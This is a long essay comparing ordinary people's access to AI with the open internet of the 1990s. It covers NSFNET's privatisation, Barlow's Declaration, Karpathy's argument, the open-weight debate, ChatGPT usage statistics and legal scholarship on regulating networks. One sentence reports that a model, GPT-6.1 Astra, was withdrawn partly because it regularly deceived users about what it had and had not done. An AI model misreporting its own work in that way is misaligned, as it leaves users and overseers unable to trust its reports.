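# Ordinary users' access to capable AI and the comparison with the 1990s internet

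## The open internet of the 1990s and what access to AI means

Between 1990 and 2000 the internet grew from fewer than three million users to more than three hundred million. By a common account, it reached the public faster than governments and established companies could set terms for it. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, some writers have argued that capable AI is spreading in the same way. The comparison depends on what made the early internet open, and to whom, and on what "access" to AI means, but writers tend to leave both vague. Typing into a chatbot is very different from keeping the system on one's own computer, though both can be called access.

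### From defense research to a public network

The US government paid for the internet's beginnings. DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense, funded ARPANET, which linked four computers in California and Utah by the end of 1969. According to *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997), the motive was that computers were very expensive and linking them cost far less than duplicating them. In the 1970s, two of the network's designers, Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf, developed TCP/IP, a set of shared rules, or protocols, that let different kinds of networks exchange data.

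In 1986 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, launched NSFNET, a network to connect researchers to its supercomputer centers. It became the country's de facto internet backbone, the long-distance network that linked smaller ones. According to NSF's *Birth of the Commercial Internet*, the number of connected computers grew from about 2,000 in 1986 to more than 2 million by 1993.

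Tim Berners-Lee designed the World Wide Web at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as a system of linked pages that would run over the existing internet. On 30 April 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the web's basic software: a simple browser, a server program and a library of shared code. CERN's *Licensing the Web* records that anyone could now "use, duplicate, modify and distribute" it. CERN's stated reason was to further common standards, and it warned that the release set no precedent for its other software (Berners-Lee, 1993, *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain*). For the next version, in November 1994, CERN kept the copyright but granted everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to use and change the code. It wanted to stop firms from turning free software into a private product.

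At midnight on 30 April 1995, exactly two years after the web release, NSF switched off its backbone. NSF (1995) said that it had begun moving the service to private companies two years earlier, and that researchers could now buy the same service commercially. It would also subsidize the regional networks that carried research traffic for four years, covering 100% in the first year and 25% in the last. In *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service*, Harris and Gerich (1996) describe how several backbones, linked at new interchange points, replaced NSF's.

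The government itself set the schedule for privatizing the internet. President Clinton argued that privatization would promote competition and create jobs, as Kate Flach recounts in TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025). This history is hard to reconcile with the idea that the internet simply escaped state control.

### How fast the public arrived

*Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations*, a 1995 Times Mirror Center survey of about 4,000 people, found that only 3% of Americans had ever used the web. Subscriptions to online services such as America Online had more than doubled in about a year, from 5 million to nearly 12 million, but only 32% of people who went online said they would miss it "a lot". By comparison, 63% of computer users said they would miss their computers that much.

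The table's American figures come from Pew Research Center's *The Internet Circa 1998* (2007), except the 1995 figure, which comes from a later Pew report and counts adults who had access. The world figures come from IndexMundi's *World* page, which copies the series kept by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

| Year | US adults online | World population online |
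| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | no figure | 0.05% |
| 1995 | 14% | 0.68% |
| 1996 | 23% | 1.32% |
| 1997 | 36% | 2.04% |
| 1998 | 41% | 3.14% |
| 1999 | no figure | 4.63% |

Early estimates of the number of internet users worldwide are uncertain. *Happy Birthday, Backbone* (Kende, 2015) gives 16 million for 1995, while 0.68% of the world's population that year would be about 39 million. It is clear enough, though, that the internet was growing. ITU (2001) counted 75,000 web servers at the end of 1995 and more than 25 million five years later.

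The open internet of the 1990s mostly reached people in rich countries. The ITU estimated that almost a third of people in developed countries were online at the end of 2000, compared with fewer than 2% in developing countries. Our World in Data's *The Internet's history has just begun* reports that almost half of Americans but under 7% of the world were online in 2000, while 99% of people in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa were still offline. Price was part of the reason. In June 2000, thirty hours of dial-up access cost an average of $56 across the OECD countries, not including the computer.

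AI has spread much faster than the early internet did. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor who worked on internet policy for the US communications regulator in 1994, points out in Government Technology's *Déjà Vu* that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users three years after its launch. But those users already had phones or computers and an internet connection. About 6 billion people were online in 2025, according to ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025). Much of AI's speed is therefore due to the internet, so growth rates alone are a poor guide to how open either technology is.

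### Why a new site needed nobody's permission

The telephone network shows what the internet's designers avoided. Isenberg's 1997 essay *Rise of the Stupid Network* describes an AT&T project to make calls sound better. Sampling the voice more often would have been the easy fix, but the whole network carried speech at a fixed 64,000 bits per second, and a new rate would have meant changing everything except the wires. The engineers boosted the bass instead, and had trouble with echo cancellers, modems and fax machines that relied on the old sound. After two years they had improved the sound noticeably, but less than they could have. On the internet, two people who wanted better sound could both install another program without involving the companies in between.

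This worked because the protocols were public, the network did little except carry data, and the machines at its edge were cheap. Cerf explains in *The open internet and the web* that anyone could build on the protocols without a license or approval. The network moved packets, which are small addressed chunks of data, and it handled an email and a web page in the same way. Kahn had set ground rules to this effect in the early 1970s. A network could join without making internal changes. The machines connecting the networks would keep no information about the individual data flows passing through them. The sender would resend any packet that went missing, and nobody would run the whole system centrally.

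The computers at either end did all of the more complicated work, and by the mid-1990s ordinary people owned those computers. The Times Mirror survey found that 36% of American households had a computer in 1995. About 18 million homes had one with a modem, but in more than 8 million of them nobody used the modem.

Someone who wanted to start a website that year needed a computer, a free server program and a connection. Berners-Lee had launched the web itself on the same terms, without having to ask any central authority first, according to the Internet Society's *Celebrating 25 Years of the World Wide Web* (2014). In *Architectural Principles of the Internet*, Carpenter (1996) recorded the community's understanding for the board that oversees the internet's design. Carpenter wrote that nobody owned the internet and "nobody can turn it off", and dismissed export controls, legal limits on supplying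 technology to foreigners, as secondary, reasoning that every country could make the necessary equipment itself.

The openness had limits even then. Most people reached the network through an internet provider, and in 2000 the largest 20 of the world's roughly 15,000 providers served about 45% of the market. Open connections also let attackers in, and Cerf traces spam, espionage and networks of hijacked computers to that open design.

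### Barlow's Declaration

John Perry Barlow, a writer and co-founder of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote the most famous statement of what the open internet meant for politics. On 8 February 1996, Clinton signed a telecommunications law that included the Communications Decency Act, which by Barlow's account threatened a $250,000 fine for using certain swear words online. Barlow was in Davos for the World Economic Forum and wrote his reply during a party.

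Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, told governments that they had no moral right to rule people online, who had never consented to it. He said governments also had no means of enforcement worth fearing, because online identities "have no bodies" and could not be physically coerced. He argued that property law would fail too, because copying anything the mind produced cost nothing, and that order would come from the users themselves, through something like the Golden Rule. His argument about consent is moral, but those about enforcement and copying are factual, and people now apply the factual ones to AI.

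Barlow emailed the text to about 600 friends, and within a month, by his estimate, at least 10,000 sites had posted it. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Does Cyberspace Exist* (2016), he admitted that he had been naive about self-government, because organized criminals and hostile states had little interest in consensus. He stood by his point about enforcement, saying that a person with reasonable technical skill could still say anything online without fear of reprisal. This claim is narrower than the original because it covers only people with technical skill.

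Barlow's *Declaration* was wrong about where the internet came from. It told governments that they could not build cyberspace "as though it were a public construction project", but the US government had paid for the internet's backbone, which it had retired nine months earlier. The National Constitution Center's introduction to the *Declaration* notes that interest in the text faded as critics attacked its account of the internet's origins and technology.

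Jovan Kurbalija, the director of DiploFoundation, makes a more basic objection in CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance*. Kurbalija argues that there is no separate cyberspace, because every email and every question to an AI is a physical event in cables and data centers in some country's territory. Kurbalija also blames the Declaration for a lasting assumption that technology should outrun the law, which AI companies have inherited. Governments and companies later regained a good deal of control over the internet, though how much is still disputed.

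### What an AI model consists of

This debate is mostly about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Software runs a stretch of text through the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this a huge number of times. Developers then train the model further on what good answers look like and which requests it should refuse.

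Running a model means putting new text through it with the weights held fixed, which takes far less computing power than training it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training text, and running takes about 2 × N operations per fragment. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments therefore takes roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An answer of a thousand fragments takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, so the training run uses as many operations as some 45 billion answers. Few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time, but many more can afford to run one that is already trained.

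Once training ends, the weights are stored in a file. At two bytes per weight, the file for the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The developer can keep the file on its own or a partner's servers and let people use the model through an app or a paid connection, which makes it a closed model. Or it can publish the file for anyone to download, run and alter, which makes it an open-weight model.

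Publishing a model's weights resembles CERN's release of source code in 1993, but a programmer can read source code line by line, while weights are numbers that even their developers can only partly interpret. Developers also often withhold the training data.

### Three kinds of access

Suppose the owner of a small guesthouse relies on an AI model to answer guests' emails in languages the owner cannot read. The owner's access to AI could mean three quite different things.

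The simplest kind of access is *use*. The owner pastes an email into a chatbot and gets a reply to send. This requires only a phone, and the model may be among the best in the world. But the company behind it can raise the price, stop serving the country, retire the version the owner is used to, or refuse a request. The guests' emails also pass through its servers. Much larger institutions are in the same position. Government Technology reports that New Jersey built its own chat program for state employees, but the program runs on a model that belongs to a private company. Owning the interface does make it easier for the state to change suppliers.

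The next is *alteration*, the ability to inspect and change the model. The guesthouse owner might train the model further on five years of old correspondence so that it replies in the guesthouse's style. The owner, or a hired programmer, can change anything in an open-weight model, including what it refuses to do, but can make only the changes the company offers in a closed one. Some companies let customers train a closed model further but keep the resulting weights on their own servers, so customers can have some power to alter a model without having a copy of it.

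*Possession* means having a copy that nobody can withdraw. A file on the guesthouse's own computer keeps working if the connection fails, the developer goes bankrupt or a government orders the developer to stop. A law could still forbid the owner to use it, but enforcing that law would require finding the computer. The copy stays the same unless someone improves it, though, and the largest open-weight models need hardware that a guesthouse would not buy.

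A person who ran a website in 1995 had all three for the web's software, but only the use of the connection, which the internet provider could cut off. Someone with a chatbot account today has only the use of the model itself. "Everyone has access to AI" describes use fairly well, at least where people are online and the companies offer their service, but it describes possession much less well.

### Two forms of the comparison

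The more modest form of the comparison is that AI, like the internet, spreads before the rules arrive. This needs qualifying even for the 1990s, since Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in a year when 23% of American adults were online. For AI, some of the official response has been quicker. David Fletcher, Utah's former chief technology officer, told Government Technology that most US states had AI strategies within a couple of years, whereas internet policy took a long time to appear.

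Even if the timing claim holds, it shows only that many people got to use AI early. Whether it is now too late for control depends on whether people have their own copies of the models. A developer can withdraw a closed model from hundreds of millions of users at once, and a government can order it to, but neither can recall a model file that people have already downloaded.

The bolder form of the argument is that AI goes further than the internet because it skipped the stage in which the state had the technology first. Government-funded researchers had the internet for two decades before the public did, while anyone could try ChatGPT from the day it launched. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the best-known version of this argument in 2025. Flach's history somewhat weakens it, because companies in the 1990s sold the internet to households, while AI companies increasingly sell to employers,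 who then require their staff to use the product. Flach grants, however, that consumer subscriptions brought in 75% of OpenAI's revenue.

The bolder form of the claim is about who first got to use a working product, which does not settle who controls it. The internet's public origin may have helped make it open, because public money paid for the protocols and the web, and the institutions that spent it were willing to give the results away. ChatGPT, by contrast, came from a company that kept the model's weights private and sold access.

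## The case that AI reached ordinary people before institutions

The bolder form of the comparison comes largely from *Power to the people*, a short essay from April 2025 by Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left. He argued that language models had reversed the usual order in which a powerful technology spreads, and that ordinary people were getting most of the benefit. His argument is about who uses AI and gains from it. Supporters of open models make a different argument, about who holds it, and the two are less compatible than they seem.

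### Karpathy's argument

New technologies usually reach governments or the military first, then corporations, and individuals last. Karpathy's examples are electricity, cryptography, computers, flight, the internet and GPS. He says this happens because new technologies are scarce and expensive at first, and using them takes training. Chatbots, by contrast, were cheap or free, ran in a browser, and understood ordinary language, including slang. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users when he wrote.

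GPS and the internet are good examples of technologies that the state had first, but flight is not. The Wright brothers were bicycle makers who paid for their own experiments and only later sold an aircraft to the army. The argument does not require the state to come first, however. It needs only the weaker claim that large organizations usually get an expensive technology before individuals do, which is easier to defend.

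Language models also passed through a company before they reached the public. In 2019 OpenAI at first declined to publish the weights of GPT-2, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT. So the reversal Karpathy describes concerns who benefited first, and he gives three reasons for it.

The main argument that AI reached ordinary people first is that the models of 2025 were passable in many fields, including law, programming, statistics and marketing, but not reliably expert in any of them. An organization already employs experts in the fields it needs, so a passable assistant only slightly improves what it can already do. An individual is an expert in at most one field, so the assistant gives them new abilities in all the others.

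As a hypothetical example, suppose a model scores 6 out of 10 at everything, and anyone who has it can work at their own level or the model's, whichever is higher. A guesthouse owner who scores 8 at hospitality, 1 at law and 2 at accounting gains 0, 5 and 4 points. A hotel chain whose specialists score 8 in all three fields gains only the time its staff save on first drafts. If the model improves to 9, the owner's gains rise to 1, 8 and 7, but the chain now gains a point in each field and can apply that gain in every hotel it runs. The first reason therefore holds only while models are worse than the experts that organizations employ.

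Karpathy's second reason is that organizations have harder problems and less room for error. Their work has to fit old computer systems, security rules, privacy law and a house style, and it is hard to describe all of that in the text a model can take in at once. An employee who passes on one fact the model invented may lose their job. The third is that culture, internal politics, retraining and bureaucracy make organizations slow to change.

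These last two reasons explain only a delay, because slow organizations eventually adapt and the room for error matters less as models become more reliable. Karpathy seems to have seen this, since he limits his claim to "at least for the moment".

### The condition he attached

Karpathy says that the distribution of benefits depends on what he calls the dynamic range of AI, meaning the difference in quality between the AI that a large budget can buy and the AI that a small one can. In April 2025 he thought the range was close to zero, and wrote that Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o as everyone else. This was a slight exaggeration, because OpenAI already sold two paid plans, but the free product was close enough to the best one that his argument still held.

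He names three methods that widen the range by turning money into better results. A developer can train a larger model on more data, let a model compute for longer before it answers, or run many copies on one problem and combine their answers. Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, narrows the range because the small model is much better than its size would suggest and costs little to run.

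Karpathy expected that if money could buy a dramatically better model, large organizations would buy more intelligence than anyone else could afford. Individuals would also be split, with rich children tutored by "GPT-8-pro-max-high" and the rest by "GPT-6 mini". He did not say how large a difference would count as dramatic. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was selling a $500 monthly plan by September 2026, so it may no longer be true that money can't buy a dramatically better model.

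### The case for open models

Everyone in Karpathy's 400 million could use ChatGPT, but almost none of them had a copy of a comparable model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, had argued two years earlier that this difference was the main danger. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and a regulator to enforce them, possibly by licensing. Howard noted that many of its authors had ties to OpenAI and Google.

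He argues that a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a device will never do harm. A rule that demands this guarantee therefore keeps the model itself from the public, who get only a narrow service instead. People inside the company that built it can still retrain the model, study its weights and use it to build the next one. If AI becomes very powerful, they will have an enormous advantage over everyone else.

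Others will then try to get full access too. Some will steal the weights, which are easy to copy, and some will bribe or blackmail people who have them. Large companies and governments can train their own models. Estimates at the time put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million. Howard thought limits on computing power would fail as well, because people could link the graphics chips in their gaming machines and train a model together. Stopping that would mean monitoring everyone's personal computer. So the restrictions would mostly exclude people who obey the law and have little money.

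Two parts of this argument conflict. If weights leak easily, power does not stay concentrated for long, and if it stays concentrated, the controls must be working. Howard reconciles them by arguing that leaks would favor criminals and the well connected. This is plausible for a while, but it depends on stolen weights staying within a small circle, and he also says that people could pass them to all their friends for free.

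Howard's alternative was to regulate what people do with models and leave development alone. He would require disclosure when someone connects an AI to sensitive infrastructure, inspect the riskiest connections beforehand, and strengthen the weak points. His example was a benchtop DNA printer that could help someone make a pathogen. He granted that securing every such printer would be a big job, but said it would be smaller than policing every computer. He also wanted the best models to be open, arguing that most people are not malicious and would use them to find and fix threats, as they do in computer security.

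The comparison with computer security is where I expect most readers to part ways with Howard or follow him. -

- It works for software, where one person can find a flaw and a single patch then protects everyone. It works less well for a pathogen, where one attacker can do damage that many defenders cannot quickly undo. Howard also thought there was plenty of time to find out, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. After three more years of progress that figure looks much too low.

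Karpathy describes ChatGPT's 400 million users as newly powerful. Howard would count them among the "have-nots", who reach AI only through "narrow portals", and he gives ChatGPT as an example of such a portal. Both can be right, since a person may gain a great deal from a service and still have no say over it.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the commercial case for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter released in July 2024 with the open-weight Llama 3.1 models. He predicted that AI would develop as operating systems had, where the free system Linux overtook closed commercial versions of Unix. He argued that developers wanted to alter their own models, keep their data private and avoid dependence on one supplier. He added that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that they were safer because more people could examine them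 and large institutions could use them to hold off small bad actors.

Meta acknowledged in the letter that giving its models away served its own interests. It did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less revenue than it would have cost OpenAI. It also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's platform, the way it had depended on Apple's phones.

A year later Zuckerberg had softened his position, writing that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). In September 2026 he was heavily promoting Muse, a consumer agent (an AI that carries out tasks for its user). Muse is free, and Meta plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026).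 A free agent lets more people use AI, as Karpathy would want, but in the 2024 letter Zuckerberg had promised developers models they could keep and change.

### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

The best evidence on ordinary users comes from inside OpenAI. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled messages sent on the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, by whether they were for paid work, and by what the user wanted, so no person had to read them. To compare occupations and education levels, the researchers used a protected system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

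Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its product is widely useful. But only OpenAI has the full records, and logs of real messages are free of the errors people make when they report their habits in surveys.

Chatterji and colleagues report that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. That is about 10% of the world's adults, sending about 26 messages each. The daily figures below come from eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), a summary of the study.

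| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not for work | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8.0 times |
| For work | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

Personal use grew much faster than work use, as Karpathy's account would predict. But UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the sample leaves out business accounts. Some employees may have moved their work questions to an account their employer paid for. The study is therefore very informative about individuals but provides almost no evidence on whether they were ahead of organizations.

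The content of the messages only partly fits Karpathy's first reason. He stressed that people could now do things they could not do before, such as building apps. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, which is still about 110 million a day. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10%, and this help is new for someone who could not afford a tutor. Writing made up 24%, but in two-thirds of those messages people asked for changes to text they already had. Some of that was translation, which the user may have been unable to do alone. Much of the rest was help with something the user could already do, which Karpathy had described as the smaller kind of gain, the kind organizations get.

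ChatGPT's users came to resemble the adult population more closely, at least by gender. Among users whose names the researchers could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. But use skewed young, with people aged 18 to 25 sending 46% of all messages from adults.

User numbers have kept rising since the study. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and in July CTV News reported OpenAI's announcement that it had passed one billion active users. The latest figure, from December, is about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Roughly one in twelve of those users pays. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches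 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. The ChatGPT and Gemini totals cannot be added together because many people use both services, and one total is weekly while the other is monthly.

### Rich and poor countries

OpenAI's reports emphasize fast growth in poorer countries. The company says that by May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. According to eDiscovery Today's summary, the unusually fast growth was in countries with a GDP per person between $10,000 and $40,000, which are mostly not poor. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), with data to June 2026, shows the fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the UN's Human Development Index. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

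Because these growth rates are measured from each region's own starting point in July 2023, they can hide a widening gap. If use rises from 1% to 5% of people in one country and from 20% to 40% in another, it grows fivefold in the first and only doubles in the second, but the gap between them widens from 19 percentage points to 35.

Rough estimates from web traffic suggest that in 2025 about 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The share of the whole population was lower, especially in the poorest countries, where many people are offline. Growth since then may have narrowed the ratio between rich and poor countries, but OpenAI's indexed figures do not show by how much. The "ordinary people" in Karpathy's argument have so far been mostly people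 in richer countries, as internet users were in 2000.

### Why wide use does not show wide benefit

Karpathy's claim was about benefit, but his evidence was the number of users. There is a reasonable case for inferring benefit from use, since people choose to use ChatGPT, most pay nothing, and they tend to use it more over time. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample excluded people who sent no messages in their first four weeks, so it describes only those who used the product at least a little early on.

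But the number of messages is a poor measure of benefit. Someone may send a second message because the first answer was useful or because it was wrong. Satisfaction is also an unreliable measure. Users were happier with answers to questions than with finished pieces of work, but people who ask for medical or legal advice often can't judge it well. Some gains also cancel out. A job applicant who polishes a cover letter with AI loses that advantage if all the other applicants do the same.

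The gains may also go mostly to people who were already doing well. Among users with graduate education, 48% of messages were for work, compared with 37% among those without a bachelor's degree. If AI raises earnings mainly through work, this difference favors the more educated, even when everyone has the same free chatbot.

David Deming, a labor economist who co-wrote the ChatGPT study, later reviewed the usage reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Generative AI had reached 56% of working-age Americans within three years, a larger share than the personal computer or the internet had reached at the same age. But Deming asked why "almost no one's job changed", and found that most people wanted help with ordinary problems. People may therefore benefit at home in ways that job statistics would miss. To measure those benefits, researchers would have to do more than count users. They would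 have to compare similar people with and without the tool on outcomes such as exam results, health or income.

### Whether organizations have caught up

Organizations have adopted more AI since April 2025. OpenAI counted more than two million business customers in July 2026. It reported 50 million paying consumer subscribers in February and 100 million paying subscribers in December, but the later figure included business plans as well as consumer ones, so some of the apparent doubling comes from the change in what it counted. OpenAI has not published how many of the 100 million were on business plans.

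My best reading is -

- and the figures are thin -- that organizations have caught up in access and may not have caught up in benefit. A customer count does not reveal what share of firms use AI, and one business account may cover a single freelancer or ten thousand employees. It also says nothing about how much of the work has changed. Governments are harder still to place, since the AI strategies of most US states are a weak sign of use.

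Karpathy's first reason is weaker now that models are more than passable across many fields. His point about room for error still matters. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. A company with legal duties has good reason to be wary of such an assistant.

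OpenAI released Dots, its agent for office work, first to some business customers and to subscribers on the expensive Pro plan, then extended it to more paying users in December 2026, as Eastmoney's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026) reports. This was not the order that Karpathy had admired in ChatGPT's release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the launch of Dots that a version for billions of people would come "someday".

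## The case that governments and companies regain control, as they did online

OpenAI could choose who got Dots first because it controls the machines that Dots runs on. Several legal scholars who studied the early internet would have expected this. They argued that a new medium looks ungovernable at first, but that control returns once most people reach it through a few companies that a government can locate and fine. On this view, the open period that Karpathy described was real but temporary.

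### Software as a kind of law

*Code version 2.0* (Lessig, 2006) updates a 1999 book in which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued against the view, shared by Barlow, that governments could not regulate life online. His main claim is that software regulates people much as law does. For example, a password keeps strangers out of a page whether or not a law forbids them to look. Because people can rewrite software, a network that is hard to regulate today may not stay that way.

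The early internet was hard to regulate because its protocols didn't identify a website's visitors or their locations. Businesses wanted this information as much as governments did. Lessig retells how the entrepreneur Cyril Houri opened his American email account in a Paris hotel, noticed that the page was advertising an American flower company, and realized that websites would pay to know where their visitors were. A company can locate visitors by building a table that matches network addresses to places and tracking the path of each visitor's data. By 2006 one such service could locate visitors about 99% of the time. Advertisers wanted this, and so did shops worried about stolen credit cards. Once companies had bought the tool for their own reasons, a government could ask them to use it to enforce its laws.

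Lessig calls the government's part a "regulatory two-step". The government first changes a technology so that it can see or control some behavior, then regulates that behavior. On the old telephone network, for example, police knew which wire to tap. Newer networks split a call into packets that follow no fixed path, so in 1994 Congress required phone companies to design their networks for wiretapping, and in 2005 the communications regulator extended the rule to internet calls. The government could enforce such rules because there were few phone companies and none wanted to be punished. Lessig expected governments to gain power over software as large companies took over writing it. He already saw this in the 1990s fight over encryption, when export rules restrained Netscape and IBM but not hobbyists.

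He granted that people could always evade such controls but thought this mattered less than it seemed. "Tiny controls, consistently enforced, are enough to direct very large animals," he wrote, comparing internet users to cows behind a wire fence.

Lessig was better at explaining how control could return than at predicting when. In 1999 he expected digital identity systems that would let the authorities trace most of what people did online, but these had not arrived by 2006. He kept the prediction and added a colleague's idea that a very destructive computer attack would give governments the political will they lacked, as the attacks of September 2001 had done for the Patriot Act. The prediction is hard to refute because it has no date.

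### The French case against Yahoo

In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu described a more direct route to control. A state can give orders to intermediaries, the companies that users have to go through, such as internet providers, search engines and credit card firms. It then does not need to reach every user. Their best-known example is a lawsuit over Nazi memorabilia.

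French law forbids offering Nazi goods for sale. In 2000 Yahoo's American auction site listed hundreds of them, and anyone in France could open the page. *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, describes the lawsuit that followed. Two French groups, an anti-racism group and a Jewish students' group, sued Yahoo in Paris in April 2000. On 22 May the judge ordered Yahoo to make it impossible for people in France to reach the auctions. Yahoo objected that no technical solution would let it comply fully.

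The judge asked three experts whether this was true. They found that Yahoo could identify about 70% of its users in France from their network addresses, and was already doing so to show them advertisements in French. Two of the three thought Yahoo could raise the figure to almost 90% by asking people who wanted to see the Nazi items to state their nationality. The third doubted that so many would answer honestly. Between about a tenth and a third of French visitors would still get through, but the judge decided that partial blocking was good enough. On 20 November he gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would face a penalty of 100,000 francs (about 15,000 euros) a day.

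In early 2001 Yahoo banned items that glorify hate groups from its auctions. The ban applied to everyone, although the French order had concerned only people in France. Goldsmith and Wu say Yahoo gave in because France could have seized its French assets. Yahoo told the American courts it had changed its policy for independent reasons. The timing makes this hard to believe but does not disprove it. Yahoo did not fully comply, since a US judge later found copies of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era coins still on sale. According to the Ninth Circuit, the French court never imposed the daily penalty, and the two groups that had sued said they would not ask for it if Yahoo kept to its new practice.

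Yahoo also sued in California, where a judge held that enforcing the French orders in the United States would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The appeals court dismissed the suit in 2006 without deciding that question. Three of the eleven judges thought the suit had come too early, and three others thought California had no jurisdiction over the French groups.

The French court therefore had power over Yahoo mainly because Yahoo had property in France. Goldsmith accepted this limit in *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, a newspaper article on the order. A small foreign website with nothing in France could ignore French law, and France would have to act against its own residents, internet providers or banks instead. Such indirect pressure can still work. Sealand, a disused tower in the North Sea, offered to host data beyond the reach of any government. According to *Enforcing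 Law Online*, Orin Kerr's 2007 review of Goldsmith and Wu's book, it failed partly because other companies would not deal with businesses based there.

### China's filtering

The French court had to persuade a foreign company, but China's government also controls its citizens' connection to the rest of the world. By 2005 China had more than 100 million internet users. According to Kerr, equipment at the border blocked traffic to and from forbidden addresses. Inside the country, services screened messages for forbidden words, censors deleted other posts later, and the police arrested some of the people who wrote them. American companies, including Cisco and Yahoo, supplied and ran some of the software.

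Jonathan Zittrain (2008) explains in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* that the blocking works partly because a forbidden page simply fails to load, and most people then visit another site instead of looking for a way around the block. But he adds that as long as people own computers that can run any program, a skilled programmer can write a tool that gets past the filter, and everyone else only has to double-click on it.

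Nearly two decades later, both the filter and the tools for evading it are still in use. Most people in China use domestic services, which developed with little foreign competition and take direct instructions from the government. This is roughly what one would expect from Lessig's fence. It is less clear how far China's experience applies to other countries. Kerr points out that few governments outside dictatorships would accept the social and economic harm of rebuilding a national network for censorship.

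### Why people choose locked machines

Lessig, Goldsmith and Wu mostly describe what governments and companies do. Zittrain adds that users help them regain control. He calls the personal computer "generative", meaning it runs whatever anyone writes for it. This allowed a great deal of invention, but also viruses, spam and crashes. People tired of these problems buy devices that only the maker can change, such as the first iPhone or a TiVo television recorder. Zittrain calls these devices "tethered appliances" because they stay connected to the maker after the sale.

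A tethered device is in effect "rented instead of owned", and a court can order its maker to change it after it is sold. In 2006 a Texas jury found that the satellite company EchoStar had infringed TiVo's patents. The court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes, millions of which were already in people's homes. The owners had done nothing wrong and were not party to the case. EchoStar could have obeyed with one software update, whereas disabling ordinary video recorders would have required sending someone to each house. An appeal had put the order on hold when Zittrain wrote.

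Zittrain's forecast came partly true. Personal computers still run almost anything. Apple opened the iPhone to outside programmers in July 2008, a few months after his book came out, but it decided which programs to allow. In 2017 it removed many VPN apps, which people use to get around network blocks, from its Chinese store, saying they broke local law. The tool that Zittrain had expected people to double-click on was no longer available on an ordinary iPhone there.

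A chatbot is tethered more tightly than any of Zittrain's examples, because the owner of an EchoStar box at least had the device, while a chatbot's user typically receives only output from a company's servers. Lessig noticed an early form of this in programs that run on a web server and send the user only the results. Free-software licenses require people who distribute a program to share its source code, but a company that keeps the program on its own server never distributes it. He worried that as more of the network worked this way, these licenses would protect less of it.

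### Wu's cycle, tested on the telephone

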